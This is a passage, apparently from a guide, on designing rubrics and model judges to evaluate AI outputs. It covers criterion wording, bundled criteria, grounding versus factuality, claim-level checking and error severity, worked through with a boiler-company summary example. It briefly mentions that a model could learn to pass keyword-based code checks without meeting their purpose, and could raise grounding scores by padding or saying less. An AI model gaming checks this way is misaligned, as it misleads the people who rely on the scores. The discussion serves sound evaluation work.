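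Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. They are probably right that the middle verdict is the hardest to judge, but some of the 20-point gap between two-verdict and three-verdict scoring comes from having fewer verdicts. Random guessing scores about 0.33 with three equally common verdicts and 0.5 with two. Merging two verdicts also removes every disagreement over which of the two applies.

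Without a middle verdict, graders have to decide whether a partly met criterion passes or fails. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers gave yes-or-no verdicts on 200 criteria and agreed with a kappa of 0.82. The model judge agreed less with each reviewer, with kappas of 0.69 and 0.64, and its errors were mostly passes on criteria they had failed. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' fails and were stricter than the experts overall, probably because the two groups treated partly met criteria differently.

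Yes-or-no grades also work poorly for some questions. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had model judges pick the better of two arguments by grading each on 14 broad qualities, such as cogency and emotional appeal. With yes-or-no grades, Qwen3-14B picked correctly in 64.9% of the 94 pairs and tied in 17. With scores from 1 to 10, it picked correctly in 90.4% and tied in one. Two other judges improved by four or five percentage points. "Is this argument cogent?" has no natural boundary between yes and no, so most decent arguments pass and the grades don't capture smaller differences between them. Pass or fail is the better default for narrow requirements with a clear boundary, such as "Does the summary mention the headaches?", and a scale with a description of each level is better for qualities that come in degrees.

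### The parts of a criterion

A rater should be able to apply a criterion from its text alone. The table shows one of the boiler company's criteria in full.

| Part | "The summary gives the status of each request as the staff notes do" |
|---|---|
| What the rater inspects | Each statement in the summary about the status of something the customer asked for |
| Evidence | The staff notes in the thread, and nothing else |
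| Pass boundary | Every stated status matches the latest note, and one mismatch fails the summary |
| Passing example | "She has asked for a £120 refund, which is with a manager." |
| Failing example | "She has asked for a £120 refund, which is approved." |
| Does not apply | The customer asked for nothing, or the summary states no status |

The criterion says which part of the output to inspect because a rater could otherwise let a correct reply to the customer make up for a wrong summary, even though the dispatcher never sees the reply. It also names the evidence, so that raters don't rely on the assumption that managers usually approve such refunds.

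The rater also needs to know which text to go through item by item. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. An omission counted as partial support. In one dataset, half of the candidates left out half of the reference's answers. Three judges were right 55% to 78% of the time when they listed the candidate's claims and checked each one, a method that doesn't check for omissions. They were right 87% to 98% of the time when they listed the reference's claims and looked for each in the candidate.

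The gap is partly due to how Zhang made the labels, because a partial answer was defined by almost exactly the same check, looking for each reference claim. In another dataset, where the wrong answers contradicted the reference, going through the candidate's claims worked about as well. For the boiler company, a rater should go through the summary to find invented claims and through the thread to find omissions.

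The pass boundary is how much of a requirement an output must meet to pass. In InfoBench, a dataset for testing whether models follow instructions, graders may answer "yes" only if the text meets the condition entirely. If every sentence must use the second person, one sentence that doesn't is enough for a "no".

InfoBench also requires a "no" when the text offers nothing to judge, as when a question concerns the second sentence and there is only one. This is sensible if the missing sentence is itself a fault, but unfair for a criterion like "the reply acknowledges earlier calls that nobody answered" when the customer never called before. Marking such cases "yes" would also be wrong, because routine replies would get credit for something they did not do. These cases need a third mark, "does not apply", which leaves the criterion out of the count for that output.

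Adding a few words of example to each criterion helps a little. When Sharma and colleagues did this, the judges' agreement with experts rose from 0.733 to 0.760 on one system's reports and from 0.709 to 0.721 on another's. Longer explanations written by a model sharply lowered agreement on the same two sets, to 0.564 and 0.528. The researchers suspect that the rewriting shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) likewise found that rewriting disputed clauses could make judges agree more with each other but not with people.

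The most useful examples are probably close to the boundary between passing and failing. The two refund sentences in the table differ only in their last few words, so a rater can see exactly what decides the grade. A failing example about a different customer's boiler would be easy to grade, but a rater would learn nothing from it.

### Criteria for a task and criteria for one input

The refund criterion works for any thread, while "The summary mentions the daughter's headaches" works for only one. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) calls these task-level and instance-level evaluation, and notes that even checklists written for one input often contain general questions that don't state the information required. For example, a rater given "Does the summary report the symptoms?" still has to find out what the symptoms were.

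In a medical example from Skalnes and colleagues, a judge has to know all the relevant clinical facts to apply the criterion "Include all relevant clinical facts." The judge knows what to look for if the criterion is instead that the response gives the dose of acetaminophen for a user who weighs 50 kg. The general version leaves the hard part to the judge rather than the criterion's writer.

*RubricRAG* compares general and question-specific criteria on health questions. It tests whether Qwen models acting as judges prefer a physician's answer to a bad one. The judges used no criteria, five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria that many questions shared, or criteria that physicians had written for the particular question. The question-specific criteria gave the highest accuracy. Both answers often met the general criteria, which produced ties. But the test favours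 specific criteria, because a model wrote the bad answers by following criteria for unrelated questions. Bad answers in real use are usually on topic, which makes them harder to detect.

When several answers pass the same criterion, its wording can be too broad to separate them. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics on 350 difficult pairs of answers. GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6% of the time with no rubric and 42.9% with one that a model had written from the prompt alone. The researchers then had a model split any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers passed. They also removed criteria that overlapped or favoured a weaker model's answers, and adjusted the weights. With these changes, accuracy rose to 73.3%.

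Their splitting rule is meant for choosing between answers, so a company that wants to catch failures shouldn't follow it everywhere. If all eight summaries mention the fumes, that criterion can't be used to rank them, but it should stay in the rubric because the next change to the prompt might lead to summaries that omit the fumes.

Specific criteria take a lot of human work. *ResearchRubrics* took more than 2,800 hours for 101 questions and 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per question. The boiler company could not do this for live threads, but it could do a much less laborious version for a fixed test set. Someone would list the critical facts of each thread once, and a single general criterion would refer to the list: "The summary mentions every fact marked critical for this thread." Live threads have no such list, so raters would use only the general criteria for them.

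### Criteria that run as code

In *ExecRubrics*, a model translates each written criterion into a Python function once, and the function then scores any number of outputs without a judge. Anyone can read the code to see how it reached a score, and the code can express conditions that a flat checklist can't. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the code can add points for recommending other antibiotics and deduct points for recommending amoxicillin without a warning.

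Dhole and colleagues had three models write the functions, each with and without access to text-processing libraries, which gave nine versions for each of three datasets. The table shows how often each method preferred the better of two texts.

| Method | Health answers | Arguments | Assistant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B reads written criteria, yes or no | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Best of nine code versions | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
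| GPT-5.5 judges without criteria | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The fastest code took an average of 0.0088 seconds, against 1.688 for the judge that read the criteria, a factor of 192.

The accuracy figures overstate the code's advantage over written criteria. The middle row shows the best version for each dataset, but a user would have to choose a version before knowing the results, and the nine scores for arguments ranged from 0.67 to 0.91. The judge in the top row, which used written criteria, was also limited to yes-or-no answers. In the 1-to-10 test, the smaller Qwen3-14B scored 0.904 on the same arguments with written criteria, so most of the code's lead on arguments may come from the format of the grades.

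Like other keyword checks, the code can also reward an invented explanation as easily as a true one. The functions that GPT-5.5 wrote for arguments look for words and phrases that signal reasoning, such as "because" and "according to", and either kind of explanation can contain them. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model could learn to pass such checks without meeting their purpose.

The boiler company can combine the two methods. A judge reads the thread and answers a narrow question, such as whether the customer reports fumes. A program then applies a fixed, visible rule that a "yes" requires the decision "escalate".

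### Edits that change agreement between people and judges

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested whether changing a rubric makes a model judge agree more with human graders. They used school essays that trained raters had graded, and InfoBench, where three experts had graded 250 model outputs with both an overall score and yes-or-no questions. The human grades came from these existing datasets, so only the model judges saw the edited rubrics.

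They measure agreement between the judge and the people with Kendall's τ, which is based on whether both put each pair of outputs in the same order. It is 1 if they always do, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

| Edit | Data | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each yes-or-no question in a separate call | InfoBench | 0.167 → 0.464 | 0.166 → 0.445 |
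| Then add three graded examples | InfoBench | 0.464 → 0.471 | 0.445 → 0.426 |
| Add background and three examples to separate calls | Persuasive essays, word choice | 0.452 → 0.554 | 0.547 → 0.507 |
| Add three examples to the overall grade | InfoBench | 0.536 → 0.585 | 0.470 → 0.578 |
| Cut a large set of examples to three | Persuasive essays, overall grade | 0.437 → 0.387 | 0.576 → 0.571 |
| Cut a large set of examples to three | Essays about one set text, overall grade | 0.629 → 0.644 | 0.666 → 0.680 |

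Asking each question in a separate call had by far the largest effect. When the judges answered all the questions in one call, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which an early impression influences later answers. On the essays, separate calls helped in most comparisons.

Examples had mixed effects. They raised GPT-4o's agreement on every essay dimension, but lowered Llama's on several dimensions of the persuasive essays. In InfoBench they made no significant difference to the yes-or-no grades, probably because they came with different questions from the ones the judge had to answer. Removing examples hurt GPT-4o on the persuasive essays, where each example came with an explanation of its grade, but helped both judges on the essays about a set text, where the examples had no explanations.

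Splitting a grade into parts did not reliably improve agreement with people. On InfoBench, GPT-4o agreed with people more on the overall score (0.536) than on the share of yes-or-no questions passed (0.464), possibly because that share counts trivial and vital requirements equally.

Whether people found a case clear mattered at least as much as any edit. GPT-4o's τ was 0.792 on InfoBench outputs that all three experts gave the same overall score, 0.559 where two of them agreed, and 0.220 where none did. If the boiler company's own raters can't agree on a criterion, rewording the judge's prompt is the wrong first step.

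Both judges date from 2024, and current models may be less prone to saying "yes" to a long list or may use examples better. Examples helped one judge but not the other, so a company should test such edits on the judge it uses.

### Criteria that bundle several requirements

A bundled criterion covers several items but receives one grade. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) measured how bundling affects scores on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical conversations with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. About a third of the criteria require "at least one of the following" or "all of the following".

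The split-and-regrade method takes a criterion that has N branches and is worth P points, and replaces it with N criteria worth P/N points each. The same grader then grades the same answers again, with the rest of the rubric unchanged. After the split, an answer that meets k of the branches earns kP/N points.

| Type of bundle | Points before the split | Points after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Any of | P if k is at least 1 | kP/N |
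| All of | P only if k = N, otherwise 0 | kP/N |

A criterion that awards full points for any one of several things inflates scores compared with separate criteria, because a reply that does only one gets credit for all of them. Suppose the boiler rubric awards 6 points if the reply tells the customer to leave the house, tells her to open the windows, or gives an emergency number. A reply that gives only the number gets 6 points, but would get 2 if the rubric had three separate criteria worth 2 points each.

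Criteria that bundle several requirements with "all of" deflate scores because partial success earns nothing. Suppose a rubric awards 6 points only if the summary mentions the smell, the headaches and the service. The model's summary mentions the smell and the service but not the headaches, so it earns 0 points. It would earn 4 if the criterion were split into three worth 2 points each.

Both effects reverse for penalties. If the rubric deducts 6 points when a reply promises a refund, opens cheerfully or blames a technician, the model's reply, which does two of the three, loses all 6. Splitting the criterion into three 2-point penalties reduces the loss to 4, so the reply's score goes up.

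In conversations that contained an "any of" bundle, splitting the bundle lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average score by 8.4 points out of 100 when the model graded its own answers, and by 15.9 when GPT-5.4 graded them. Splitting "all of" bundles raised the average by 18.9 points in the conversations that had them. The structure of the criteria is the likely cause, because a grader that had only become stricter or more lenient would have moved both scores in the same direction. The answer met exactly one branch in 52 of the 219 "any of" bundles whose branches the parser could separate.

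The overall effect was smaller, because many conversations have no bundles and the effects of the two kinds partly cancel out. Splitting every bundle lowered six models' scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one grader and by 0.6 to 2.2 under another. Their ranking stayed the same under both. In a comparison that added a seventh model and used only the 313 conversations it shared with the others, two models swapped places under one grader, but they were only 0.3 points apart.

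Splitting bundles mostly raised scores on MentalHealthBench, where 53% of the "any of" bundles are penalties, compared with 11% on HealthBench Professional. Bundling therefore matters most to someone who reads a score as an absolute level, such as a company that releases a model only if it scores at least 80.

Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing bundled requirements as separate items, but they note that the author may have intended the bundle. Their experiment shows that the scoring rule changes the result, but it doesn't show which rule is right. If a reply can get a customer help by either giving the emergency number or transferring the call, one is enough, and splitting the requirements would penalize the reply for not doing both. If a reply confirms an appointment, the day is of little use without the time, so "all of" is the right rule. One way to choose a rule is to imagine an output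 that meets only one of the requirements and ask whether it gives the reader all, part or none of what they need.

### Splitting "accurate and complete"

"The summary is accurate and complete" requires several things at once without listing them. The language model's summary of the boiler thread fails this criterion, but so would a summary whose only fault was leaving out the boiler model. The dispatcher needs most of the facts separately, so the company should split the criterion.

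| Criterion | Result for the model's summary |
|---|---|
| Every cause and event in the summary appears in the thread | Fail: the loose seal |
| The summary gives the status of each request as the staff notes do | Fail: the "approved" refund |
| The summary mentions the smell of fumes | Pass |
| The summary mentions the daughter's headaches | Fail |
| The summary mentions the service on 3 March | Pass |
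| The summary mentions the two unanswered calls | Pass |
| The summary mentions the request for a refund | Pass |

The first two criteria apply to every thread, and the other five come from this thread's list of critical and important facts. The first is narrower than "every claim comes from the thread" so that the false approval fails only the second criterion. An engineer can now tell from each fail what to fix. Four passes out of seven would still be too high a score for a summary that leaves out a child's headaches, so the criteria can't all have the same weight.

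## Factuality and grounding

The model's summary of the boiler thread includes the claim "The technician left a seal loose", but nobody in the thread mentions a seal, so the claim is ungrounded. An engineer might later find a loose seal, but the summary would then have been right only by luck. The claim is still a fault, because a dispatcher who reads the summary can't tell a lucky guess from something the customer or a colleague reported.

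A claim can also be grounded but false. Suppose the customer misremembered the date and the company serviced her boiler on 5 March. "The boiler was serviced on 3 March" then matches the thread but is false. Grounding is whether a claim matches the source, and factuality is whether it is true, so a claim can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

| | True of the world | False |
|---|---|---|
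| In the thread | "She has asked for a £120 refund" | "The boiler was serviced on 3 March", if the customer has the date wrong |
| Not in the thread | "The technician left a seal loose", if an engineer later finds one | The same claim, if every seal is tight |

An attributed claim can be true even if its source is mistaken. For example, "The customer says the boiler was serviced on 3 March" is true whatever the real date, because it only reports what she wrote.

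### Which tasks need which criterion

A summary mainly needs grounding. A dispatcher who reads a summary of a thread wants to know what is in the thread, and a rater can check that using the thread alone. Checking factuality would mean phoning the customer or sending an engineer. An answer to a general question, such as how often a boiler needs a service, needs factuality because it may have no source.

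The reply to the customer should be both grounded and factual. Its claims about her case should come from the thread, but a good reply might also warn her that carbon monoxide has no smell, which is true but isn't in the thread. A rater who applied the grounding criterion to the whole reply would fail it for including this useful safety advice. The company could instead write one criterion requiring every claim about the case to come from the thread, and another requiring every claim about safety to agree with an approved safety sheet. Raters would still be comparing the safety claims with a document, because they can rarely inspect the world directly. They check factuality against evidence that someone has decided to trust, so mistakes in that evidence lead to mistakes in the grades.

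Answers with citations also need two checks, one for whether each cited work exists and one for whether it supports the claim. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming, followed up on the answers, and told the models to cite sources for factual claims. They used a model judge to make both checks on answers outside programming. One answer included a citation to a real paper on the SimpleQA dataset as evidence that the dataset covers time-sensitive knowledge, although according to the paper, answers must not change over time. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, the best configuration they tested, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. Newer models may do better, but a reader who only checks that a cited paper exists would still miss cases where it doesn't support the claim.

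Fan and colleagues argue that grounding in a supplied document is a poor measure of a model's tendency to hallucinate, because it also depends on whether the model obeys an instruction to use only that document. Distinguishing hallucination from a failure to follow that instruction matters to someone studying why models make errors, but less to the boiler company, whose dispatcher is misled either way.

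### From a summary to a score

Evaluators usually grade either criterion by splitting the output into claims and checking each one. FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, checked each "atomic fact" in biographies against external evidence. Fan and colleagues describe claim-by-claim checking as the standard approach for open-ended text.

To grade the boiler summary, a rater first splits it into claims. Its last sentence contains two claims, that the customer asked for a refund and that the refund is approved. The rater then rewrites each claim so someone who hasn't seen the summary can understand it, for example by replacing "she" with "the customer". Next, the rater checks each claim against the thread and labels it supported, contradicted or absent.

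| Claim | Evidence in the thread | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has smelled fumes since Tuesday | "Since Tuesday there has been a smell of fumes" | Supported |
| The company serviced the customer's boiler on 3 March | "you serviced it on 3 March" | Supported |
| The technician who serviced the boiler left a seal loose | None | Absent |
| The customer has called twice and nobody answered | "I have called you twice and nobody answered" | Supported |
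| The customer has asked for a £120 refund | "I want a refund of £120" | Supported |
| The company has approved the refund | "Her refund request has gone to a manager" | Contradicted |

The score is the share of claims that the source supports:

$$\text{grounding} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}} = \frac{4}{6} = 0.67$$

This is a kind of precision, and the title of the FActScore paper calls it "factual precision". It ignores what the model left out.

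The formula treats absent and contradicted claims alike, but an engineer trying to fix the model should look at them separately. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) reports human labels of the two kinds of error in news summaries. Models trained on one dataset more often contradicted the article, while models trained on another more often added information that wasn't in it. The paper also automates the check by turning a summary into questions and having a model answer them from the source. For the boiler thread, "What is the status of the refund?" would get the answer "with a manager", which conflicts with the summary. "What did the technician leave loose?" has no answer in the thread.

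### Where the procedure goes wrong

The score depends on how finely the rater splits a summary into claims. A rater could split the same boiler summary into ten claims by separating the smell from the day it began, the service from its date, the two calls from the lack of an answer, and the refund request from its amount. Eight of the ten would be supported, raising the score from 0.67 to 0.80 even though the summary contains the same two errors. Scores are comparable only if raters use the same splitting rules, and it helps to report the number of unsupported claims too.

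Splitting text into small claims can also hide an error in how two facts are joined. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tested summaries of short stories. In one summary, a gay man turns the main character down and calls her a Karen. In the story, one man turns her down and his husband calls her a Karen. "A man turned her down" and "a man called her a Karen" are both supported, but the combination is wrong. Splitting can create errors too. If a summary reports that the customer *suspects* a loose seal, a rater who extracts "a seal is loose" has turned her suspicion into a fact. Attributions, conditions and negations should stay attached to the claim they modify.

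Rewriting a claim so that it can be read on its own can change its meaning. Suppose a summary reads "The customer is worried about her daughter. She keeps getting headaches." If the daughter is the one with headaches, a rater who replaces "She" with "the customer" will mark a correct claim as ungrounded.

"Absent" means only that the rater found no evidence, so the label's reliability depends on the search. SAFE, a widely used automatic checker, runs several web searches for each claim but reads only the short extracts in the search results. It can therefore reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or a footnote. The judge in *HalluHard* downloads the full text, including PDFs. On about 120 claims, it agreed with people 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. These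 claims came from only ten answers, so the gap between the two checkers is uncertain. A two-entry boiler thread avoids the problem because the rater can read all of it.

Even with the evidence in hand, raters may disagree about how much inference to allow. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a boy whose parents rescued him from a pit. The summary states that they "jumped in", which is likely but not in the article. In the boiler case, most readers would similarly assume that "The smell began after the service", but the thread doesn't specify which Tuesday the customer means. The criterion has to settle such cases in advance. A reasonable rule for this company would allow paraphrase and simple arithmetic but forbid any cause, diagnosis or order of events that the thread doesn't state, since a dispatcher might act on those.

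Hedged statements need a rule too. "The technician may have left a seal loose" is almost impossible to prove false, but the hedge doesn't make the claim any better supported by the thread. The criterion could specify that a claim with "may" is grounded only if the source raises the same possibility. Dropping a hedge that appears in the source is also an error. If the customer had written that the smell *might* have started on Tuesday, "since Tuesday" would overstate what she knew.

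Finally, a model can raise its score by saying less or by padding. Without its two bad claims, the boiler summary would score 4 out of 4. A summary that read only "The customer has asked for a refund" would also score 100%, but it would be useless to the dispatcher. Adding the boiler model, the customer's nine years with the company and the hours when she can take calls would raise the original score from 4/6 (0.67) to 7/9 (0.78) without correcting either bad claim.

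### The FACTS benchmarks

FACTS Grounding tests whether a model's long answers are grounded in a supplied document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its current version and three related tests. Model judges first check whether a response is grounded, and a single ungrounded claim fails it. They also disqualify responses that evade the request by saying too little. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell might answer that the company "faced challenges in Q3", which is grounded but doesn't explain the fall.

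| Test | What the model works from | What counts as correct | Best score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding v2 | A supplied document | No ungrounded claims, and the response addresses the request | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74.2% |
| Parametric | Its own knowledge, without tools | The answer matches a reference confirmed in Wikipedia | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.4% |
| Search | A web search tool | The answer matches a reference | Gemini 3 Pro, 83.8% |
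| Multimodal | An image and its own knowledge | The response covers the essential facts and contradicts none | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.9% |

The results show that grounding and factuality are separate abilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on Parametric and 36.2% on Grounding, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% and 69.9%. The headline FACTS score, which averages all four tests, puts o3 (52.0) slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (50.4). A company choosing a model to summarise threads would do better to look at the Grounding score alone.

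Multimodal fails a response for one wrong detail, even if the response includes everything essential. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was in white text in the corner, when it was in black text below the painting. The boiler company might find that too strict for a minor error, but about right for an error about a hazard.

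Parametric shows that when a model can decline to answer, its measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether declined questions are counted. Across all questions, o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 (57.0% to 55.7%). But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, and on the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 was more accurate (64.3% to 58.2%). GPT-5 mini declined 67.6%, so it answered about half of its attempted questions correctly but only 16.0% of the full set. Someone who would act on a wrong answer might prefer the figure for attempted questions, as long as they also see how many the model declined.

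Scores from different versions of FACTS Grounding aren't comparable. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the test, the top model scored 83.6%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the Grounding board with 76.17%, according to Doroshenko's newsletter on AI benchmarks. The current version uses the same prompts but newer judges, so the lower scores don't show that models got worse.

The judges are a weak point. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses that people had rated, of which about 252 were grounded and 68 were not. Their published precision and recall imply these counts:

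| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught, of 68 | Grounded responses wrongly failed, of 252 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 72% |

A judge that passed every response would have been 79% accurate without catching any bad ones. These two judges are more useful, but a single verdict from either isn't very reliable.

Other tests give quite different numbers for the same model. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) presents FaithJudge, a model judge that is given errors people have already marked in other models' responses to the same articles, which makes it agree with people more than earlier automatic methods do. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, but Gemini 2.5 Flash failed about 30% of the time on FACTS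 Grounding. The documents, judges and pass rules all differ, so neither figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash predicts how often a model would invent something about a boiler. The headline claim in Martindale (2026), *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, that the new model is the least likely to hallucinate doesn't predict this either, and "hallucinate" could refer to factuality or grounding.

### How people label grounding

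Researchers usually test model judges against human labels, often a single label of "faithful" or "unfaithful" for each summary. A summary is usually defined as faithful only if every sentence in it is faithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) asked whether people follow that rule or label a summary faithful when most of it is right.

Zhang and colleagues had five open-weight models label each sentence of the summaries in four datasets as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0), and combined each summary's labels by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum is strict, because one 0 makes the whole summary 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one error gets 0.67. They checked which score correlated better with the human labels. On two datasets, including HaluEval, the largest, the mean correlated better for all five models. The best model's correlation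 on HaluEval was 0.47 using the mean and 0.39 using the minimum. On the other two datasets, the mean correlated better for three of the five models.

Errors by the judges could produce the same pattern. A judge that is wrong about 10% of sentences will wrongly flag at least one sentence in about a third of faithful four-sentence summaries, which lowers the minimum much more than the mean. Zhang and colleagues calculated how accurate the judges had to be to rule this out, and in a manual check of 492 sentences, all five judges were accurate enough.

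They also looked for the errors directly. They took summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence, and an annotator checked the flagged sentences against the source. Across the four datasets, 61 of 78 were unfaithful. Summaries flagged this way made up 40% of those that people had labelled faithful in one dataset, but only 2% in another.

Some of the FACTS judges' false alarms could therefore be real errors that people had missed. More generally, a judge tuned to agree with one label per summary may become lenient. A busy rater asked for one overall verdict might well pass a summary that is right on only four of six points, so the boiler company should have raters label each claim and use a program to apply the pass rule.

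Labelling smaller pieces of a text helps find errors but doesn't catch all of them. Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of checking 96 model-written summaries of amateur short stories. When they asked for one label per summary, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers called 97% of the summaries faithful, Upwork freelancers 64%, and the researchers themselves 45%.

The researchers then had three freelancers label every sentence. The freelancers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85, and found errors in 35 summaries. The researchers also labeled the summaries themselves, settling the labels by discussion, and caught errors that the freelancers had missed. In a third method, GPT-4 suggested possible errors and other freelancers decided whether they were real. When the researchers merged the results and removed false alarms from the GPT-4 method, 60 of the 96 summaries contained errors.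 The share of faithful summaries fell from 63.5% under the first freelancers' labels to 37.5%.

| Method | Unfaithful summaries found, of 60 | Found by no other method |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers label each sentence | 35 | 2 |
| Researchers label each summary, then discuss | 43 | 4 |
| Freelancers check GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 6 |

The third method found the most but also wrongly failed 15 faithful summaries, because GPT-4's suggestions sometimes led people to see errors that weren't there. The merged labels are imperfect, since the researchers accepted every error reported under the first two methods. Fiction with twists and unreliable narrators is also harder to check than a customer complaint. Still, three raters in almost complete agreement missed 25 of 60 bad summaries, so high agreement is not evidence that raters have found the errors. For a few dozen test threads, the boiler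 company could use both a sentence-by-sentence reading and a model that suggests errors, with the gas engineer settling any differences.

### A third label for ambiguous claims

Some disagreements remain however carefully people read. Koupaee and colleagues argue that some sentences have two reasonable readings, one grounded and one not. For example, a news summary refers to events "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is wrong if this means that Trump commented on Brexit, but right if Brexit is a separate event.

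The researchers propose labelling such cases "ambiguous". Linguists applied the label to sentences from summaries of meetings, and two experts made the final decisions. Of 770 sentences, 131 (17%) were ambiguous. Problems with context caused 34% of these cases, as when a summary takes a correct statement out of context. Unclear meaning and unstated inference each caused 29%. When the researchers removed the ambiguous sentences, automatic graders agreed more closely with the human labels.

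The label "ambiguous" is useful, but it covers two problems that need different remedies. The Trump sentence is badly written, and a better summary would have only one reading. The sentence about the parents who "jumped in" to the pit is clear, and raters disagree only because nobody has told them how much inference to allow. The boiler company should fix the second problem by rewriting the criterion. It should keep "ambiguous" for sentences with two readings and count them as faults if the wrong reading would change what the dispatcher does. "The customer has smelled fumes and called twice since Tuesday" could mean that she made both calls since Tuesday, which the thread doesn't state, but a dispatcher would do the same thing either way. "The customer reported a smell of fumes, which staff have passed to a manager" is worse, because someone could think that the manager is dealing with the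 fumes when staff have passed on only the refund request.

The automatic methods in this study were still weak at detecting ambiguity. In the best one, several copies of Llama 3 generated arguments for and against a summary, which were then checked to see whether both sides had a sound case. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, was 71.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and a current model might do better, but for now a person should probably make the final decision.

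### Error types and severity

The formula weights every claim equally, so an error in the customer history counts as much as a false statement that the fumes have cleared. A more useful criterion distinguishes errors by type and by what a reader might do because of them.

Airbnb does this for the notes that a model writes during customer-support conversations, which the next member of staff relies on to continue the case. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, print the instructions for the model judge. It answers five separate questions about accuracy:

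- Does the summary interpret the customer's issue correctly?
- Does it interpret staff members' promises correctly?
- Does it interpret their other actions correctly?
- Does it assign the right role to each person?
- Are dates, amounts and currencies correct?

Promises get their own question, which makes sense because a colleague may have to keep them. If a note includes an invented callback, either somebody makes an unnecessary call or a customer who has heard about the callback waits for one that never comes. If it includes an invented past action, the next person may skip a step that nobody has taken. Separate questions also help locate faults. Wu and colleagues traced lower accuracy in French notes mainly to numbers, such as "quatre-vingt-quatre" (literally "four twenties and four") for 84.

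Human raters are instructed to account for severity by considering only information that affects how staff understand or handle the case. The model judge similarly ignores errors in confirmation codes, though such errors could matter a great deal in a different system.

The scores are harder to interpret. On 1,200 conversations, the company's final model scored 0.996 for truthfulness and an untuned version of the same model scored 0.989. The scores may be so close to 1 partly because the judge is told to answer "yes" to several questions when a note contains nothing of the relevant kind. Human raters can choose "not applicable" instead.

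On 522 expert-audited cases, the judge's verdicts on truthfulness were 93.5% accurate, slightly better than the human annotators' 92.9%. But its precision was 0.41 and its recall 0.73. With accuracy so high, those figures must refer to detecting the rare untruthful notes. Roughly six in ten of the notes it flagged as untruthful were truthful, and it missed about a quarter of the untruthful ones. The human annotators did worse, with a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.46. A company that reported only accuracy would not notice the false flags or the missed notes.

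The boiler company could set severity by asking what a dispatcher would do if they believed the claim.

| Type of error | Example | What a dispatcher might do | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong hazard | "The smell has gone" | Send nobody | Critical |
| Invented commitment | "The refund is approved" | Arrange payment, or confirm it to the customer | Important |
| Invented action or cause | "The technician left a seal loose" | Send someone to fix the seal and look no further | Important |
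| Wrong background detail | "A customer for eight years" | Nothing different | Minor |

Severity depends on the particular claim as well as its type. An invented action such as "an engineer has already visited and turned off the gas" is a critical error because it could leave a family in a house full of fumes. The criterion should therefore have raters start with the severity assigned to the claim's type and raise it if the claim could delay help.

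Under this scheme, the model's summary has two important errors, the loose seal and the approved refund, and no critical ones. That result is fair for grounding but misleading for the summary as a whole, because the most dangerous flaw is that the summary omits the headaches, which no check of its claims can detect.

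## Completeness and relevance

Without its two bad claims, the boiler summary is fully grounded:

> The customer has smelled fumes since Tuesday. The boiler was serviced on 3 March. She has called twice and nobody answered. She has asked for a £120 refund.

But a dispatcher who read the summary would probably conclude that nobody in the house is ill, because they would expect a summary that includes a refund request to mention a sick child too. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that an omission leaves no text in the output to inspect. To find one, a rater needs a list of what the output should contain.

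### Asking a judge what is missing

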